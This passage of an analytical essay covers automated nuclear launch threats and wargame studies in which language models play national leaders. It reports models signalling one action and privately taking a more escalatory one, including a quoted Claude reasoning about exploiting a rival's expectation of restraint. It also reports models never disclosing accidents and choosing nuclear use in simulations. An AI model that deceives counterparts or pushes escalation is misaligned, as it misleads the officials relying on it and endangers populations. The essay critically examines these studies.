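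Explicit threats worked better than the ambiguous one. In the 2025 version of Schwartz and Horowitz's research, 35 percent of the first public sample thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 percent for the explicit threats. Support for using missiles and aircraft despite the threat fell from 54 to 45 percent. The difference was smaller among members of Parliament, whose average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34 percent to about 39 percent.

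The added effect of automation was less consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compared automated with ordinary explicit threats in three studies:

| Effect of automation on | UK public, September 2023 (800 people) | UK public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | up 12.3 points (p < 0.001) | up, significant | up 0.6 points, not significant |
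| Support for defying the threat | down (p < 0.05) | down, not significant | down about 9 points (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Estimated risk of accidental nuclear use | up over 13 points, significant | up, significant | up 1.6 points, not significant |

In the first study, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. The second study used weaker wording that left out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This was probably more realistic, since a real system might well have an override. With this wording, automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to back down.

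The nine-point effect among MPs is a difference of about ten people, and a p-value of 0.02 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 point to 17. On the original seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04 in the 2025 version of the paper. Judging by the notes in that version, this appears to be from a one-sided test; if so, a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Each MP also read all the versions being compared, so some could have guessed what the researchers were testing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this rarely changes answers much.

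Automation was supposed to work mainly by making the threat more credible, but it made MPs less willing to defy Russia without making them think nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat gave them a better excuse for backing down. Chance is also a serious possibility. In the first study, which surveyed the public, credibility explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down, so other causes may have contributed there too.

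Explicit threats had drawbacks for Russia. They made the public see it as more threatening, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not add significantly to these effects, perhaps because they were already strong. The researchers did not ask MPs these questions.

The public and MPs also disagreed about accidents. Fear of an accident could help Russia in the way Schelling described. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. If so, automation may frighten voters more than the politicians who decide whether to fight.

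### Dead Hand and the problem of proof

The Soviet Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, is the closest real precedent. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act before any launch.

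Its purpose also differed from that of the threat in the experiments. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it was a defensive system meant to guarantee retaliation after a first strike. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs something similar for the same reason. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not.

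Dead Hand was not much use as a signal because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said it was partly meant to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out an uncertain warning if they knew retaliation would follow anyway. If he was right, it might have made a hasty launch less likely.

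To coerce a rival with an automated launch system, a state would need the rival to know about the system and believe that nobody could switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the state could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or tell the rival privately. If Russia built such a system, a test would show that it can launch a missile, but not that Putin lacks an override. Letting NATO inspect the software might show whether he has one, but would also help NATO find ways to disable the system.

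In wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, many players who could hack an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) did so. A launch system that a rival might hack is unreliable, and the rival could be tempted to strike while it believes the system is disabled.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a target need not be certain, since even a modest chance that the system is real increases the danger of defying it. That is true, but they told respondents in their experiments that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which is the hardest part to establish. Without that assurance, the effect would probably be smaller.

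A government would also probably not give up control. If an automated system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of mistaking something for a NATO strike, the chance of an unordered nuclear launch over a 30-day crisis would be about 3 percent. American warning computers produced serious false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980, and a system built to detect ordinary strike aircraft would have more opportunities for error than one built to detect nuclear explosions.

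A leader who wanted the benefit of the threat would do better to claim that the system was automatic and secretly keep the ability to override it. A rival that suspected this might defy the threat. If the leader was bluffing, they could still prevent a launch, but if the system really was automatic, nobody could.

### Pledges of human control

A government can also send the opposite signal by promising to keep humans in charge. The statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 provided for no inspections or penalties, so a state secretly automating its launch system could have agreed to it too. The statement is fairly believable mainly because leaders have good reasons of their own to keep control. Those reasons are weakest for a government that fears a strike on its leadership, and the Soviet Union built Dead Hand because of that fear.

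*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines how governments and companies could make promises about AI more believable. The paper, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's tying hands and sunk costs. Instalment costs are those the sender keeps incurring over time, such as continuing verification of AI systems. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but may later recover them, as with investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

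A public pledge about nuclear weapons ties a government's hands only if someone will punish it for breaking the pledge. A law is somewhat stronger, since changing it usually requires an open debate. Spending on launch equipment that physically requires two officers to act would be a sunk cost, but a rival would have to see the equipment and might suspect that another route bypassed it. Regular visits by foreign inspectors would be the most convincing, but they would expose details that every nuclear power wants to hide. Governments might more realistically tell each other which tasks they have automated. These statements would be hard to check, but they would at least make later contradictions noticeable.

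States that pledge to keep a human in the loop would first have to agree on what the pledge means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about national positions or about what "human control" and "human-in-the-loop" mean. The Soviet Dead Hand system would arguably satisfy such a pledge, because an officer in a bunker made the final decision. A system that gives a president three minutes to approve a recommendation nobody can explain might also satisfy it.

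The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* says the American-led Political Declaration on military AI recommends keeping humans in the loop in all nuclear decision-making. The first version, from February 2023, had such a provision, but the version that other governments endorsed that November left it out.

A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, Trump had not rescinded the statement by Biden and Xi on human control. Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control. Russia, which inherited Dead Hand and may still operate some form of it, has made no such pledge. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the growing consensus on human judgment as the best protection available for now, while diplomacy and legislation lag behind the technology.

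## Language models playing leaders in simulated nuclear crises

The players in RAND's and CSIS's games had to imagine how a rival's AI would behave. Since 2024, researchers have also given the leaders' roles to language models, the software behind chatbots. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts that every model escalated and that nobody could find a pattern that predicted when. GPT-4-Base, the only model whose developer had not trained it further by rewarding answers that people preferred, escalated most. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options.

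Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, then built a game that records a model's announcements separately from its actions.

### The rules of Payne's game

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) covers 21 games and 329 turns played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The two states in the games, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more warheads and better technology, while Beta has a much larger army and a leader whom the briefing describes as unpredictable.

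On each turn, a model assesses the crisis in writing, including how credible the rival is, and then forecasts the rival's next action. It then publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which can differ from the signal. The ladder has 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Payne gives each option a value between −95 and 1000, but the models are given only verbal descriptions.

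Both sides in Payne's game move at the same time, and each sees the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the action it was supposed to announce. One appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but the next gives the timing described here. The delay limits what the game can show about signalling, because a real warning arrives while the other side can still give way. In the game, a signal about the current turn can only affect how far the rival trusts later signals. The models could also make conditional threats about future turns, which are closer to real crisis signals.

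When a model chooses any action at the nuclear level, even announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons, an accident may raise the action by one to three rungs, with a probability of 5 to 15 percent. Only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was unintended. Territory then shifts towards whichever side acted more forcefully, and a lead of five points ends the game.

### What the models announced and what they did

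Claude's actions matched its signals 72 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. When they did not match, Claude more often went further than it had signalled and GPT-5.2 more often stopped short. Payne writes that Gemini exceeded its signals at every level, but his figures show that it fell short of them on 26 percent of turns and exceeded them on 24 percent.

Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones went beyond what it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. Some of Claude's private reasoning supports this interpretation. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an article for his university, he quotes Claude explaining that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation",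 meaning the rival's expectation of restraint.

However, Payne's scoring method exaggerates the contrast. He counts a match whenever the action is within 50 points of the signal, apparently at every level. Most of the conventional options are ten points apart, so a model that announces military exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) is counted as matching its signal. Most of the nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of one rung counts as a mismatch. He also seems to have grouped the turns by action rather than by signal, and when an action is near the top of the ladder, the signal can't be much higher. Claude probably did exceed its signals more often once nuclear weapons were involved, but the 84 percent figure overstates its earlier honesty.

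Payne also reports how high each model climbed:

| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 percent of games, and many headlines reported this as the share of games with nuclear use. The true share may be lower, because the count includes every action from 450 upwards, and the options at 850 and 950 are only threats. The count also includes actions that the accident rule produced and the models did not choose.

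The models never chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. Their mildest action was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (about 7 percent of the time). Payne scores this as the status quo, though a government that had already advanced might consider it a large concession.

Rivals de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of 285 conditional threats. Payne does not say how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the effect of the threats is unclear. Rivals de-escalated 25 percent of the time after nuclear-level actions of any kind, and 18 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use or worse. Payne's article mistakenly gives the 25 percent figure for tactical use, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeats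 the error.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that a model consider telling its rival about an accident, but none did, though the rival would have had no way to verify an admission. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, a mistake Jervis also described human leaders making. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias".

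### Did credibility speed up escalation?

Deterrence theory generally holds that states are safer if they believe each other's threats. Payne argues that mutual credibility sped up escalation in his game. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, the crisis became nuclear on turn 4, and one side had won by turn 7.

The rules could produce this result. A player that believes its rival is about to make a nuclear threat can give way and lose territory, or choose something more forceful. On the last turn of that game, one Claude made a strategic nuclear threat (850) while the other made an ordinary nuclear threat (350). The Claude that made the strategic threat won, after being almost four points behind two turns earlier.

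But the finding rests on three games in which models played copies of themselves, and the other two do not support it. GPT-5.2 also rated its copy as highly credible, but neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The two Geminis distrusted each other and went nuclear on turn 1, sooner than either trusting pair. The scenarios also differed, with the Claudes playing a contest between a rising and a declining power and the GPTs playing a test of alliance leadership.

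The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the effect of credibility depends on what a rival expects. In games without a deadline, opponents predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 and kept up the pressure. GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models.

### GPT-5.2's last turns against Gemini

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline. It won six games and lost two, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports a similar pattern in another set of simulations, where nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, well before its state collapsed.

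According to the briefing for the Regime Survival scenario, defeat means the end of the government. The game stops after turn 20. GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini as the deadline approached.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | Action in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) | 175 |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Full-scale conventional assault (80) | 80 |
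| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725) | 1000, after an accident |

Just before turn 19, GPT-5.2 had signalled a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional attack. Gemini judged that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted that it would make an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2's last signal was accurate, but Gemini had to choose its own move without access to it. The accident rule then raised GPT-5.2's action by three rungs to strategic nuclear war, and the game ended.

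Several footnotes in the paper list GPT-5.2's choice as 1000, but the main text lists it as 725, which fits the model's private reasoning much better. GPT-5.2 described low-yield strikes on military targets inside the disputed territory, "explicitly avoiding population centers", and was planning for turn 20. In its other strategic nuclear war, also against Gemini, it chose a final nuclear warning (950), which the accident rule again raised to 1000. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war.

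Gemini's forecast would have been badly wrong even without the accident. Payne says GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint to surprise its opponent, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. These three turns do not show that GPT-5.2 bluffed on turn 18 to prepare a surprise on turn 19. It may have become more willing to use nuclear weapons as time ran out.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the accident rule because it can only cause escalation. In reality, a technical failure could also stop a missile from launching. The rule caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars in the study, so those two are poor evidence of what GPT-5.2 would deliberately do.

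### How much the rules explain

Twenty-one games are very few for comparing three models across seven scenarios. GPT-5.2's sharp reversal under deadlines could be due to chance. If deadlines had no effect on a model that won half of its 12 games against the others, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The increase in how far it escalated is more convincing evidence of an effect than the change in its results, because its actions changed so much.

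Payne also acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios' stories. Models in the First Strike scenario are told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and those in Regime Survival are told to consider all options. Some human players would probably launch too if they took those instructions literally.

The scoring also rewards force. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes wargames in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players, leading two nuclear-armed states, found ways out of a border crisis, and did so again after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that an instruction to win may explain much of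 the escalation in other studies. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say how much the free choice of moves mattered. They propose running a single model a few hundred times to find out.

Another possible explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats far more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. This plausibly explains why models justify escalation so easily, but it can't be the whole explanation. The models in League and Dawson's study were presumably trained on much the same texts, and they still avoided war in two of the three set-ups.

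Panda and Reddie's more basic objection is that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how human leaders would behave. That seems right, so Payne's results can't be used to estimate the chance that a real crisis turns nuclear, but they are still relevant to governments that consult models. The three models are also out of date. The version of Claude is from May 2025, and all three companies have since released models that may play differently.

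### What changes a model's answer

Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues ran a much larger test of single decisions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), they gave eight models 151 scenarios in thousands of variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers in which the model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

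Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95 percent arises because Payne's figure counts games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 48 percent of games that long would include it. The rest presumably comes from differences in the models, the scenarios and the rules.

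In the benchmark, the models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by about 4 to 8 percentage points in three models and made no significant difference in the other five.

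The models often gave different answers to the same crisis. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers were the same for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The language a model reasons in can matter more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed state that could destroy a rival without nuclear weapons and face no retaliation. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When neither side was ahead, its launch rate was 93 percent in English and 17 percent in Japanese, but when the state was losing badly, the rates were 97 and 90 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar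 effect only when the state was already winning. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93 percent of the time in every language.

To separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning language, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to think in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But the instruction to reason in English, which had nothing to do with strategy, had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

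GPT-5.2 appears in all three studies. It almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark, reached Payne's threshold for nuclear use in 64 percent of games, and launched almost every time in Touchent's game, where the prompt included its leaders' expectation that it would win. A government could not predict the model's advice from any one of these results.

Simple changes to a model's settings or instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. The average escalation score fell by 48 percent when they lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to nearly 0. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Each figure comes from ten runs of one model. Payne's models also had to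 reflect before every move, but reflection did not always restrain them. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and then made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

Elbaum and Panter measured how far the nations escalated but not whether they achieved their aims. Less escalation is usually welcome in a crisis, but a model told to favour less escalation may also recommend restraint towards a rival that is about to attack.

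### Asking a model about a rival

Jensen and colleagues, using a looser count than the one above, list seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia, that have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Such a commitment would not stop a leader's staff from asking a model what a rival's missile movements mean. Payne likewise thinks the results matter mainly because models are starting to advise human strategists.

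Payne's models often forecast their rivals' actions well. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the rival's action 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. But most turns in a crisis resemble the one before, and Payne does not report how accurate a forecast of no change would have been. The largest errors tended to come when a rival broke its pattern. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and judged that GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat showed weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. A model that relies on a rival's record is least reliable when the rival changes its behavior, which is also when a leader most needs help.

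The staff should therefore ask the same question many times, reword it, swap the names of the countries and try another language. If the answer changes, the evidence probably does not settle the matter, and they should tell the leader so. If it stays the same, it could still be wrong because, as League and Dawson argue, repeated runs of one model share the same faults. Staff should also ask whether an accident could explain the rival's action, since Payne's models seldom seem to have taken that possibility into account.

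Keeping the task of interpreting a rival's signals separate from that of giving advice would also help. A prompt that favours de-escalation is reasonable when a leader wants options, but it could distort an estimate of whether the rival is preparing to attack. A government also has good reason to keep secret which model it uses, because a rival that knew could test its signals on the same model and send whichever one produced the reading it wanted.
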